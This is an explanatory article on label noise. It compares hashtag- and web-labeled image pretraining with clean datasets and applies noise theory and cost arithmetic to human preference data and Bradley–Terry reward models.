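# Large weakly labeled datasets versus small clean datasets: lessons from earlier machine learning for human preference data

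## The choice between many weak labels and few clean ones

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples paired with answers, called labels, so that the model can later predict labels for unlabeled examples. A label may be the name of the animal in a photograph, "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or the words spoken in a recording. Human annotators often label examples one at a time, which makes large datasets slow and expensive to label.

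Labels vary widely in cost and reliability. A clean label is one that somebody made or checked with care for the task at hand, and that the dataset's users treat as correct. A weak label is a cheap by-product of something people were already doing, such as adding a hashtag, writing a caption or voting on an answer, and nobody checks it. Researchers in image recognition, language processing and speech have long had to choose between a few clean labels and many weak ones. Developers of language models now face the same choice, because they train the models partly on human preference data, which are records of which of two responses a person judged better.

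### How labels train a model

During training, a model takes in an example and outputs a probability for each possible label. The loss measures how badly that output fits the label in the dataset. For classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label. If a picture is labeled "brown bear" and the model gave "brown bear" a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. An optimization procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to the next batch of examples. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so if the dataset mislabels the bear as a wolf, training pushes the model toward "wolf".

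Image models are usually trained in two rounds. Pretraining, the first and larger round, teaches the model general features, such as responses to textures and shapes, that are useful for many tasks. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset for the task of interest. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, described this recipe as the basis of nearly all the leading vision systems of the time. To fine-tune a network, they replaced its last layer, which has one output for each pretraining label, with a randomly initialized layer that has one output for each class of the new task, and trained the whole network again. They also used a stricter variant, in which they froze the pretrained network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. This variant gives a better idea of how good the pretraining was, because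 extensive fine-tuning can hide faults in the pretraining.

A team can pretrain on weak labels and keep its clean ones for fine-tuning. It also needs some clean labels for testing, because an accuracy score means little if the answers in the test set are wrong.

### One photograph, two kinds of label

To get a clean label for a photograph of a brown bear on a boulder beside a river, a research team shows it to an annotator along with a fixed list of categories. The annotator picks "brown bear", and two more people confirm it.

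Suppose the photographer posts the same picture on Instagram with four hashtags: #brownbear, #rock, #travel and #tbt. The tag #brownbear matches the clean label. The tag #rock is true of this picture, but other people put it on pictures of guitarists. *Separating Self-Expression and Visual Content in Hashtag Supervision* (Veit, Nickel and colleagues, 2017) used it as an example of an ambiguous tag. #travel is about the trip. #tbt stands for "throwback Thursday", and Facebook, which trained image models on such tags, listed it among those that refer to nothing visual. The river has no tag, although one would have been correct, and another photographer might have written #ursusarctos instead of #brownbear. Veit and colleagues attributed these defects to users writing hashtags to express themselves rather than to describe an image objectively.

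Mahajan and colleagues turned tags like these into training labels with very little cleaning. They chose a vocabulary of hashtags, merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, discarded every tag outside the vocabulary, and divided the target equally among the remaining tags. If #tbt is discarded and the other three tags stay, the target for the bear photograph is one third brown bear, one third rock and one third travel, whereas the clean label would put all the weight on brown bear.

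The advantage of the hashtags was quantity. The standard training set of ImageNet, the hand-labeled collection on which most vision researchers then pretrained, has 1.28 million images. The largest hashtag set had 3.5 billion, about 2,700 times as many.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Many requests to a language model have no single right answer against which a developer could check a response, but people can still compare responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that one of the core intuitions behind the method is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The basic unit of the data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for which was judged better. The label is relative, and Lambert points out that the "chosen" response is often not correct, only better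 than the alternative.

A reward model is a model trained on such pairs to give any response a score. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing its final layer with a layer that outputs a single number. Since the dataset contains comparisons and no scores, they need a rule that connects the two, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference d between their scores, through the logistic function:

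P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the recorded choice. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "logistic regression on reward differences".

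Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, and Response B falsely explains that the sky reflects the oceans. Partway through training, the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, so the difference d is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 percent. If the label favors A, the loss is 0.31, and training pushes d up with a gradient of size 0.27, which is 1 minus 0.73. If a labeler found B more convincing and chose it, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes d down with a gradient of size 0.73. The wrong label has a larger effect here because the model gave it a lower probability, and a correct label with the same probability would have the same effect.

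If 73 of 100 labelers choose A, the 73 small pushes up balance the 27 large pushes down, and d settles at 1. If 90 choose A, d rises to about 2.2. If 90 choose B, d falls to about −2.2, and the false explanation gets the higher score. The result is less exact in a real model because the same parameters have to fit every pair in the dataset. But the scores still tend to reproduce the proportions in the labels, and the formula has no separate term for which explanation is true.

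In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect preference pairs, and fit a reward model to them. The language model then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A simpler method, called best-of-N, samples N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Both methods use the reward model in place of human judgment on responses that no human has rated, so any errors it learned from its labels affect its scores.

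Preference labels, like image labels, can be weak or clean. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project of Alibaba's Qwen team, derived weak labels from votes on public forums. It took a post as the prompt, randomly drew two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and labeled the one with more net votes as preferred. This produced about 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange alone. For comparison, *WorldPM* also used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several trained annotators labeled each item under written guidelines and their labels were checked for consensus. HelpSteer2 yielded about 7,000 pairs.

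"Clean" means something different for preference labels than for image labels. If an annotator labels a bear as a wolf, anyone can point out the mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. A preference label is therefore clean if it was collected through a careful procedure, and checking the label mostly means checking that procedure.

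### What a fixed budget buys

Reliable labels are expensive because the usual way to get one is to ask several people about the same example and take the majority answer, which multiplies the price by the number of people. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of annotation costs, used a policy for deciding when to stop asking, which cut the cost of repeated labeling by 35 percent and kept more than 99.9 percent of the majority labels. This saving is useful but small compared with the difference in price between checked and unchecked labels.

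For simple text classification, *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) put the price of a ChatGPT label at under $0.003, about a twentieth of what a crowd worker charges. The gap is wider for preference labels, which take more reading and thought. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above $10, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, $10,000 buys at most about 10,000 human judgments. If three people judge each pair, that covers about 3,300 pairs, or only about 330 at $10 a judgment. The same sum buys more than a million AI labels. Unlike hashtags and votes, these labels are made on purpose, but they are just as likely to go unchecked. Hashtags and votes cost nothing to annotate, though somebody still has to collect them and pay for the computing. One of Mahajan and colleagues' networks took about 22 days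 to train on the 3.5 billion images using 336 graphics processors.

How to split a budget between two grades of label is also a question with a mathematical answer, at least in simple cases. Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, worked one out in which a buyer wants to predict how a response scores on several criteria, such as factuality, relevance, safety, clarity and style. A detailed annotation gives a score for each criterion. A cheap one gives only an overall rating, which mixes the criteria in some proportion. For K criteria and known proportions, they proved that the buyer should spend money on overall ratings only if the following product exceeds K:

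(price of detailed ÷ price of overall) × (noise variance of detailed ÷ noise variance of overall) × (sum of the squared weights)

With five equally weighted criteria and equal noise, the sum of the squared weights is one fifth, so overall ratings are worth buying only if a detailed annotation costs more than 25 times as much as an overall rating. The threshold is higher if the buyer has to learn the weights from the data. However cheap overall ratings become, they can reduce the prediction error by at most a fifth, because they don't measure how the individual criteria differ.

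A low price alone is therefore not enough reason to choose cheap labels, even in a model whose assumptions favor them. Xu and colleagues' cheap label is vaguer than their expensive one, but they assume its noise averages out, whereas a hashtag or a vote may be wrong.

### The argument from precedent

The argument for using many weak labels starts with the limits of hand labeling. Facebook reported in its account of the hashtag project that hand-labeled datasets were close to their practical size limit and that labeling billions of images by hand was not feasible. Its researchers used hashtags as training labels instead, and their best network reached 85.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time.

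Wang and colleagues started from the same difficulty in preference data, where manual annotation is hard to scale but forum votes are abundant. They also drew on a second precedent, the finding that a language model's loss falls as a power law as the model's size and the amount of training text increase, and argued that such scaling laws can be extended to preference modeling. Askell and colleagues had already proposed in 2021 adopting the two-round recipe from vision more or less directly, by pretraining on forum votes and then fine-tuning on a small set of human comparisons.

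Behind proposals of this kind lies an argument that can be written out in four steps:

1. In earlier fields, models trained on large weakly labeled datasets beat models trained on small clean ones.
2. They did so because the errors in the labels were mostly random and cancelled out, the advantage in volume was large, training did not memorize the wrong labels, and clean data was at hand for adapting the models and testing them.
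3. Human preference data meets these same conditions.
4. So a large enough volume of preference labels will overcome the errors in them.

Past successes support the conclusion only when combined with the explanation for them. If weak labels succeeded in image recognition for some other reason, preference data could meet every condition on the list and still give poor results. Preference data might also meet some conditions and fail others. The sections below therefore test each premise separately, beginning with the difference between errors that cancel and errors that repeat.

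## Random and systematic label errors

Suppose a research team pays annotators to label wildlife camera photographs as "bear" or "wolf" to train a classifier, and one label in ten is wrong. The effect on the model depends on which photographs are mislabeled as well as how many. The mistakes may do almost no harm in a large dataset, or they may set a minimum error rate that more data can't remove.

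Under uniform flips, every label has the same chance r of being wrong. Annotators who can tell wolves from bears but press the wrong button one time in ten would produce this pattern. Under class-dependent flips, the chance of a mistake depends only on the true animal. Annotators who expect bears might call 30 percent of the wolves bears, but only 10 percent of the bears wolves. Under input-dependent flips, the chance varies with the photograph, so annotators might mislabel 2 percent of the daylight pictures and 40 percent of the night ones.

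A shared error is one that nearly all annotators make on the same input. Suppose the annotators' guide shows only gray wolves, and almost everyone mistakes a black wolf for a bear. A second annotator would catch a misclick but not this error, because they have read the same guide.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, describe these patterns with a single function, which gives the probability that the recorded label differs from the true one, given the input and its true class. For uniform flips, the function is constant. For class-dependent flips, it has one value per class, and in the general case it can vary with both input and class. A shared error, such as the one on the black wolves, corresponds to a region of inputs where the function is close to 1. Real errors are seldom uniform or dependent on class alone. For example, Im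 and Grigas note that annotators are more likely to mislabel a blurred image than a sharp version of it.

### Why uniform flips cancel

The label "bear" has the value +1 and "wolf" has the value −1. For a photograph x, m(x) is the average true label of photographs that look like x. A sharp picture of a bear has m = 1. A murky shape that is a bear 70 percent of the time and a wolf 30 percent has m = 0.4. The best possible classifier answers "bear" wherever m is positive and "wolf" wherever it is negative.

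Under uniform flips, a label keeps its value with probability 1 − r and changes sign with probability r, so

expected noisy label = (1 − r) × m(x) + r × (−m(x)) = (1 − 2r) × m(x)

At r = 25 percent, the murky shape's average label drops from 0.4 to 0.2. Every other photograph's average also halves, and none changes sign. As long as r is below one half, the factor 1 − 2r is positive, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) states the same relation in terms of probabilities. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) applies it to a simple classifier that compares the average positive example with the average negative one. Flips multiply the direction this classifier learns by 1 − 2r, which changes none of its decisions.

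When r is one half, the factor is zero and the labels are as random as coin tosses. When r is above one half, the factor is negative. Angluin and Laird (1988), who introduced this model of noise in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, point out that such labels still contain information, but as much about the opposite of the right rule as about the rule itself.

Random flips make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose 90 percent of careful judges would prefer response A to response B, which is a score difference of about 2.2 under the Bradley–Terry model. If 20 percent of the recorded choices are flipped at random, only 74 percent favor A, and the fitted difference falls to about 1.0. A still ranks above B, but by less than half the original margin. A buyer who knows the flip rate can correct for this. *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries* (Aslam and Decatur,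 1994) shows how to recover any average over clean labels from noisy ones by subtracting the contribution of the flips and dividing by 1 − 2r, where r is the flip rate.

### What random errors cost in data

The sampling error in an average of n labels is typically proportional to 1/√n. If flips shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2r, the sampling error must shrink by about the same factor for the signal to stand out as clearly as before, which takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels.

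| Noise rate r | Signal left, 1 − 2r | Labels needed, relative to clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

The cost is mild at first and rises very steeply near one half.

Angluin and Laird derived the same factor in a different way. They imagined a customs official learning a rule for spotting smugglers from the results of luggage searches, some of which are wrong. The right rule disagrees with the recorded results at the noise rate r, and a rule that misjudges a share d of travelers disagrees at the rate r + d(1 − 2r). If r is 25 percent, a rule that is wrong about one traveler in five disagrees with 35 percent of the records, 10 percentage points more than the right rule. The official can therefore pick the rule with the fewest disagreements, provided there are enough records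 that a bad rule is unlikely to have the fewest by chance. The number of records needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates.

Suppose the official is choosing among 1,000 candidate rules, accepts an error of 20 percent, and wants to be 98 percent sure of success. By Angluin and Laird's argument, about 900 searches are enough at a noise rate of 10 percent, 2,300 at 25 percent and 14,400 at 40 percent. With perfect records, about 54 are enough, because a single disagreement is grounds to reject a rule. Fewer may sometimes be enough in each case. The official doesn't need to know the noise rate, only that it is below one half.

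*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) derives the same factor for majority votes. A decision tree sorts examples into groups and gives each group its most common label. The number of examples needed to preserve this majority under uniform flips is proportional to 1/(1 − 2r)² and to the inverse square of the majority's lead among the true labels. A group whose true labels are nearly tied therefore needs many examples even at a modest noise rate.

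Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that a cleverer method can't get by with much less data in the worst case. They defined the relative signal strength, κ, as how strongly the noisy labels favor the best answer relative to how strongly the true labels do. For uniform flips between two classes, κ is 1 − 2r. If κ is the same everywhere, the excess error of any method that sees only noisy labels is at least of the order of (1/κ) × √(1/n) in the worst case, so when κ halves, n has to quadruple to keep this bound the same. Ordinary training that ignores the noise comes within a logarithmic factor of the bound, if the model is flexible enough to represent the best classifier for the noisy labels.

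The factor also gives a rough rule for buying labels. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) recommends multiplying the price of each type of data by the square of the factor by which correcting for its noise inflates the loss, then buying the type with the lowest product first. For uniform flips, the correction divides the loss by 1 − 2r, so a label that is wrong 40 percent of the time is worth buying if it costs less than about a twenty-fifth as much as a clean one. Human preference labels cost about a hundred times as much as AI labels, or more. If all the errors in the AI labels were uniform flips, they would be the better purchase at any noise rate up to 45 percent. The case for weak labels is therefore very strong when errors are uniform, but this calculation doesn't show how strong it is when they aren't.

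### More classes, more tolerance

Image datasets often have hundreds or thousands of classes, and uniform flips are even less harmful there. Suppose there are K classes and a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other K − 1. Each wrong class then receives a share r/(K − 1) of the labels, while the right one keeps 1 − r. The right class remains the most common label as long as

r < (K − 1)/K

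Random label errors spread evenly across the wrong classes leave some signal as long as the error rate is below that of labels chosen uniformly at random. That threshold is 50 percent with two classes, 90 percent with ten, and 99.9 percent with the thousand classes of the standard ImageNet task. With ten classes and 80 percent noise, for example, the right label still appears 20 percent of the time and each wrong one about 9 percent.

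Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for trained models in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If a model's estimates of the noisy label probabilities become exact as the data grows without limit, its decisions become as good as those of the best classifier for the true labels. This holds at any uniform noise rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, because uniform flips then preserve the order of the class probabilities. They also trained image networks on ten-class datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs. Accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate approached 90 percent.

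They then moved every wrong label to the next class in the list instead of scattering the wrong labels over nine classes. The limit dropped from 90 percent to 50 percent, because all the errors for a given class now went to a single wrong class. Tolerance of label errors therefore depends both on having many classes and on the errors being scattered among them. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so its limit is 50 percent from the start. This makes image models' tolerance of very noisy labels, shown in the dilution experiments in a later section, a poor guide to preference data.

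Priebe and colleagues' theorem assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the assumption about flexibility and put a condition on the loss instead. They call a loss symmetric if, for any prediction, the losses for all K possible labels add up to the same constant. In that case

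average loss on noisy labels = constant + (1 − rK/(K − 1)) × average loss on true labels

Below the threshold the multiplier is positive, so the same model minimizes both sides, however limited the set of models. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) restates this guarantee for symmetric losses, again in the limit of infinite data. The mean absolute error is symmetric, but the negative logarithm, which most classifiers and reward models use, is not, because it has no upper limit and a confident prediction can produce a very large loss on one wrong label. A developer who trains with the negative logarithm therefore has to rely on the model's flexibility.

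### When one class attracts more errors

The annotators in the earlier example label 30 percent of wolves as bears and 10 percent of bears as wolves. If a photograph shows a bear with probability p, it gets the label "bear" with probability 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.6p. This exceeds one half whenever p is above one third. A model that learns the noisy labels perfectly will therefore answer "bear" for a murky shape that has a 60 percent chance of being a wolf.

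Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave the general formula. Let u be the share of bears labeled as wolves and v the share of wolves labeled as bears, with u + v less than 1. The best classifier for the noisy labels then answers "bear" when

p > (1/2 − v) / (1 − u − v)

The threshold is one half when the two error rates are equal. When they differ, it moves, and more data only brings the model closer to the wrong threshold. This affects only ambiguous photographs. If every picture clearly shows one animal or the other, p is always near 0 or 1 and no classification changes. Priebe and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Lugosi that bounds the error of a model that learns the noisy probabilities exactly but doesn't know the two rates. In the bear example, with rates of 10 and 30 percent, the result implies that the model's error is at most twice the lowest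 achievable error.

If the rates are known, there are two repairs. One is to give the mistakes different costs. Natarajan and colleagues showed that in this example an error on a photograph labeled "bear" should count 0.4 and an error on one labeled "wolf" 0.6, because the label "wolf" is the more trustworthy. The classifier that minimizes this weighted error on noisy labels is the best classifier for the true ones. The other repair rewrites the loss. For a photograph labeled "bear", the corrected loss is

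(0.7 × loss for "bear" − 0.1 × loss for "wolf") / 0.6

and for one labeled "wolf" it is

(0.9 × loss for "wolf" − 0.3 × loss for "bear") / 0.6

A photograph that really shows a bear gets the first expression 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. When the two expressions are averaged in these proportions, the "wolf" terms cancel and exactly one "loss for bear" remains. The noisy data therefore gives the same training signal as clean data on average, but the signal varies more from one example to the next. On an artificial dataset in which 40 percent of the labels were wrong, these methods reached over 88 percent accuracy.

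In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates, and *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) proves that this can itself slow learning. However, *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a gamma-ray astronomy study, notes that a model can learn the correct ranking of examples directly from the noisy labels, and that only the cutoff is missing. A small set of clean labels can supply that cutoff. Preference data allows an even simpler remedy. If labelers favor whichever response they read first, the developer can show the two responses in random order, which averages the unequal error rates into the same chance of a flipped label for either response.

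### When the error rate depends on the input

The calculation for uniform flips still works if r varies between photographs, provided that, for any given photograph, a bear and a wolf would be equally likely to get the wrong label. The expected noisy label becomes (1 − 2r(x)) × m(x), which has the right sign wherever r(x) is below one half. Im and Grigas credit this result to Menon and colleagues. In the wildlife example, the night pictures, at 40 percent noise, need about 25 times as many labels as clean ones would, while the daylight pictures need hardly any extra, but with enough data the best classifier is the same as with clean labels.

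Ghosh and colleagues' proof shows that, under a symmetric loss, each photograph effectively counts in proportion to the signal left in its label, here 0.2 at night and 0.96 in daylight. These weights don't matter if a single rule fits both kinds of photograph perfectly, but a model that has to trade one kind off against the other will favor daylight. In the worst case, its average loss on true labels could be five times the minimum.

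In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) applied this theorem to preference pairs, where people plausibly make more mistakes comparing similar behaviors than very different ones. They built a symmetric loss for reward models and proved that, in a limiting case, such errors leave the optimal reward function unchanged as long as the error rate on each pair stays below one half. The usual Bradley–Terry loss has no such guarantee. In three simulated control tasks, reward models trained with the new loss matched or outperformed those trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

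Uniform errors can do more harm in practice than errors that depend on the input. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) compared uniform flips with real mistakes from image searches at the same ten noise rates. On a dataset of car models, networks trained from scratch averaged 78 percent accuracy with the real mistakes and 54 percent with the uniform flips. Jiang and colleagues suggest that mislabeled web images do less harm because they still resemble the class they were assigned to.

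The general case, in which the error rate depends on both the input and its true class, is harder. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) assumes that the two flip rates at each input add up to less than 1, so the labels still carry some information about the true class at every input. But the noise moves the decision threshold by a different amount at each photograph, so no single correction can restore it. Im and Grigas proved that in the worst case this leaves an error proportional to the average noise rate, however large the dataset is. They concluded that learning from noisy labels is then impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

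### Where more labels make things worse

Now suppose that black wolves appear in 6 percent of the photographs and that annotators call 80 percent of them bears. For these pictures 1 − 2r is −0.6, so the average label has the wrong sign. Collecting more labels per picture then makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. A single label is wrong 80 percent of the time, the majority of five independent labels 94 percent, and the majority of 25 more than 99.9 percent.

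If annotators make no other mistakes, the noise rate of this dataset is only 4.8 percent. A model trained on it will still keep labeling black wolves as bears, no matter how many photographs the team adds. In a second dataset, 30 percent of the labels are flipped uniformly at random. By the sample-size rule, this dataset needs about six times as many labels as a clean one, but with that many, a flexible model can approach the best possible classifier. With enough data, the second dataset therefore gives the better model, even though its noise rate is six times as high.

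Zhu and colleagues' theorem covers this situation too. If the noisy labels favor the wrong answer on a share ε of inputs, the excess error in the worst case is at least

ε × (K − 1)/K + a term of the order of (1/κ) × √(1/n)

where κ now describes the signal on the remaining inputs. More data shrinks only the second term. With two classes and ε = 6 percent, the first term is 3 percent. It is half of ε because a learner that somehow knew which pictures were affected could guess at random on them and be right half the time. An ordinary model has no such warning and may get all 6 percent wrong. Since training that ignores the noise is already close to optimal, a better algorithm won't remove this error, and the missing information has to come from somewhere other than the noisy labels.

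Theorists have also studied errors chosen by an adversary to do as much damage as possible. Angluin and Laird report a result by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of problems, no algorithm can succeed if the share of malicious errors is as large as the error the learner is willing to accept. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts this with random flips, which allow high accuracy at any rate below one half. Annotators are not adversaries, but they can do about as much harm as one with the same number of wrong labels if their mistakes are concentrated on one recognizable kind of animal.

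### How much an unlimited supply of biased labels is worth

Suppose a developer wants to know the quality of one response on a scale from 1 to 5 and asks n people to rate it. Each rating is the true value, plus a bias b that all raters share, plus a random error with standard deviation s that is different for each rater. Perhaps everyone is a little too impressed by the response's confident tone. When the developer averages the ratings, the random errors partly cancel and the bias stays. The expected squared error of the average is

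b² + s²/n

With a bias of 0.1 points and a standard deviation of 0.5, b² is 0.01 and s² is 0.25.

| Number of ratings | Squared error, unbiased raters | Squared error, biased raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.010025 |

For a single rating, the bias hardly matters because the random error is 25 times as large. With 10,000 ratings, the bias accounts for nearly all of the error. The error of the biased average never falls below 0.01, which unbiased raters reach with 25 ratings, so an average of more than 25 unbiased ratings is more accurate than an average of any number of biased ones.

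By the same arithmetic, biased labels can be better when clean ones are scarce. If the developer can afford only ten unbiased ratings, 17 biased ones give a slightly smaller error. An unlimited supply of biased ratings is as accurate as (s/b)² unbiased ones. Halving the bias to 0.05 raises this number from 25 to 100, and a bias of 0.01 raises it to 2,500. Cheap labels with a very small shared bias can therefore be better than any clean dataset the developer could realistically buy.

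The example concerns a single quantity, whereas a reward model estimates the quality of many responses. Collecting 25 clean ratings for each of 10,000 responses would take 250,000 ratings. A reward model can need fewer because it combines information from similar responses, which also affects whether the biases cancel. If raters overrate some responses and underrate others for reasons unrelated to anything the model can detect, the biases act like random errors and tend to cancel across the dataset. But if raters consistently overrate a confident tone, the model can learn to reward confidence, and it will then overrate confident responses that were never rated.

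## Image recognition trained on hashtags and web labels

Between 2015 and 2022, researchers at Facebook, Google and Stanford trained image models on captions, search results and hashtags instead of hand-made labels. Their largest training sets grew from about 100 million images to 3.6 billion. These experiments are the main evidence for the first premise of the argument from precedent, that models trained on large weakly labeled datasets beat models trained on small clean ones. But most of them tested a slightly different claim, because the better model had usually trained on weak labels first and then on clean labels, while the comparison model had trained on the clean labels alone.

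### Captions from Flickr

Hand-labeled image collections grew slowly. COCO, a dataset for locating objects in pictures, took annotators more than 20,000 hours. In *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*, Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015) asked whether a network could learn equally good features without any hand-made labels. They took about 99 million photographs from Flickr and used the words in each one's title, hashtags and caption as its labels. They dropped the 500 most common words, such as "the" and "of", and in their main experiments kept the 1,000 most common of the rest. The labels were still very noisy. For example, one caption names the architects of a student residence in Copenhagen and links to a page showing where the photographer stood.

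To test the features, they froze the trained network and fitted a simple classifier on top of it for each of seven other datasets, then did the same with a network pretrained on ImageNet. With AlexNet, a seven-layer network, the two kinds of pretraining worked about equally well on most of the datasets. The Flickr network reached 53.2 percent accuracy on indoor scenes, against 53.8 for the ImageNet network, and 51.7 on human actions, against 51.3. It did much worse on flower species (69.7 against 80.3) and on ImageNet's own classes (34.9 against 53.6), though the ImageNet network had an advantage on the latter because it had already trained on those classes.

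With GoogLeNet, a newer design that did better on ImageNet, training on Flickr gave worse results than training on ImageNet on all seven datasets. Joulin and colleagues suspected that GoogLeNet had too little capacity, meaning too few adjustable parameters, to learn from such complex data. Training on about 80 times as many images therefore matched ImageNet training with one network design and fell short with the other. The match was still remarkable, because nobody had labeled the Flickr photographs for the purpose, but the networks needed tens of millions of them to learn good features.

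### Search results as labels

Weak labels outperformed clean ones more clearly in telling apart bird species, dog breeds or aircraft models. Clean labels for this task are unusually expensive because they usually require experts or an elaborate crowdsourcing system. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition*, Krause, Sapp and colleagues (2015) searched Google Images for each category name and used that name as the label for every picture returned. They collected 9.8 million images of 26,458 kinds of birds, butterflies and moths, aircraft and dogs.

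Some of the pictures showed nothing from the intended group, such as a map of a bird's habitat or a T-shirt with the outline of a dog. Krause and colleagues checked 1,000 images from each group by hand and found the highest share of such pictures, 34 percent, for butterflies and moths. Other pictures showed a bird of the wrong species, and these were harder to count because identifying them takes an expert. As a rough check, the researchers applied a classifier trained on clean labels. Its predictions differed from the search labels somewhat more often than from the labels in a clean test set. They also tried a simple filter that removed every picture the search had returned for more than one category.

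The table shows the percent accuracy of the same type of network after training on different data. CUB and Birdsnap are collections of bird photographs covering 200 and 500 species, respectively.

| Training data | CUB birds | Birdsnap | Aircraft | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training set | 84.4 | 78.2 | 88.1 | 80.6 |
| Web images, unfiltered | 87.7 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 78.5 |
| Web images, filtered | 89.0 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 78.4 |
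| Web images of many more categories, then filtered ones | 91.9 | 82.8 | 90.9 | 78.4 |
| The same, then the clean training set | 92.2 | 83.9 | 94.5 | 84.0 |

Training on unfiltered web images beat training on the clean set on two of the four datasets. One of these, CUB, has only about 30 clean training images per species, whereas Birdsnap, where the web images did worse, has about 95. On dogs, web images alone never matched the clean set. Combining weak and clean labels worked best on all four datasets, and the clean labels still added 3.6 points for aircraft and 5.6 for dogs at the end.

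Label quality mattered less than one might expect when the number of images was equal. Krause and colleagues also paid annotators to check dog pictures from Flickr, with three people voting on each. A network trained on these pictures reached 78.8 percent accuracy, compared with 78.4 percent for one trained on the same number of filtered search results. For the 200 bird species, they estimated that it took about two web images to match the training value of one clean image.

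Krause and colleagues also found a systematic error in the clean labels. Several photographs in the CUB test set are labeled "hooded oriole" but show the black-hooded oriole, a different species that isn't among the dataset's 200. The test counted the web-trained model's answers on these pictures as mistakes. Krause and colleagues point out that a model trained on the benchmark's own training set can learn such irregularities and score higher as a result. A clean test set therefore measures accuracy fairly only if it doesn't share the errors of the training labels.

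### 300 million images with one label in five wrong

The next largest dataset was Google's internal JFT-300M. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes how an algorithm labeled it, starting with more than a billion pairs of an image and a possible label. The algorithm combined raw web signals, links between web pages and user feedback to select the pairs most likely to be right. This left 375 million labels on 300 million images, in 18,291 categories. About 20 percent of these labels were still wrong. The researchers could not estimate how many correct labels were missing, but they filled in some using a hierarchy of categories, so that a picture labeled "apple" was also labeled "fruit".

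One example of a wrong label is tortoise-shell glasses labeled as tortoises. The labeling algorithm used text, links and user behavior, and the two things share a word. This error is systematic, so a larger dataset made in the same way would contain more glasses labeled as tortoises.

Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on JFT-300M for two months on 50 graphics processors and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The network reached 79.2 percent accuracy, compared with 77.5 percent for the same kind of network trained on ImageNet alone. This gain of 1.7 points is modest, given that JFT-300M has roughly 250 times as many images as ImageNet. About 11 percent of the ImageNet test images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, but the gap stayed about the same when those images were excluded. Pretraining on JFT-300M also improved results on locating objects, outlining them, and finding the joints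 of human bodies.

For the first two of these tasks, Sun and colleagues compared pretraining on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images with pretraining on the full 300 million. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling added about the same number of points, though the first took 20 million more images and the last took 200 million. The extra images mattered more than the detail of the labels. With 30 million images, a network that learned all 18,291 categories did only slightly better at locating objects (31.9 against 31.2 on the standard score) than one that learned just the 941 categories that correspond to ImageNet classes.

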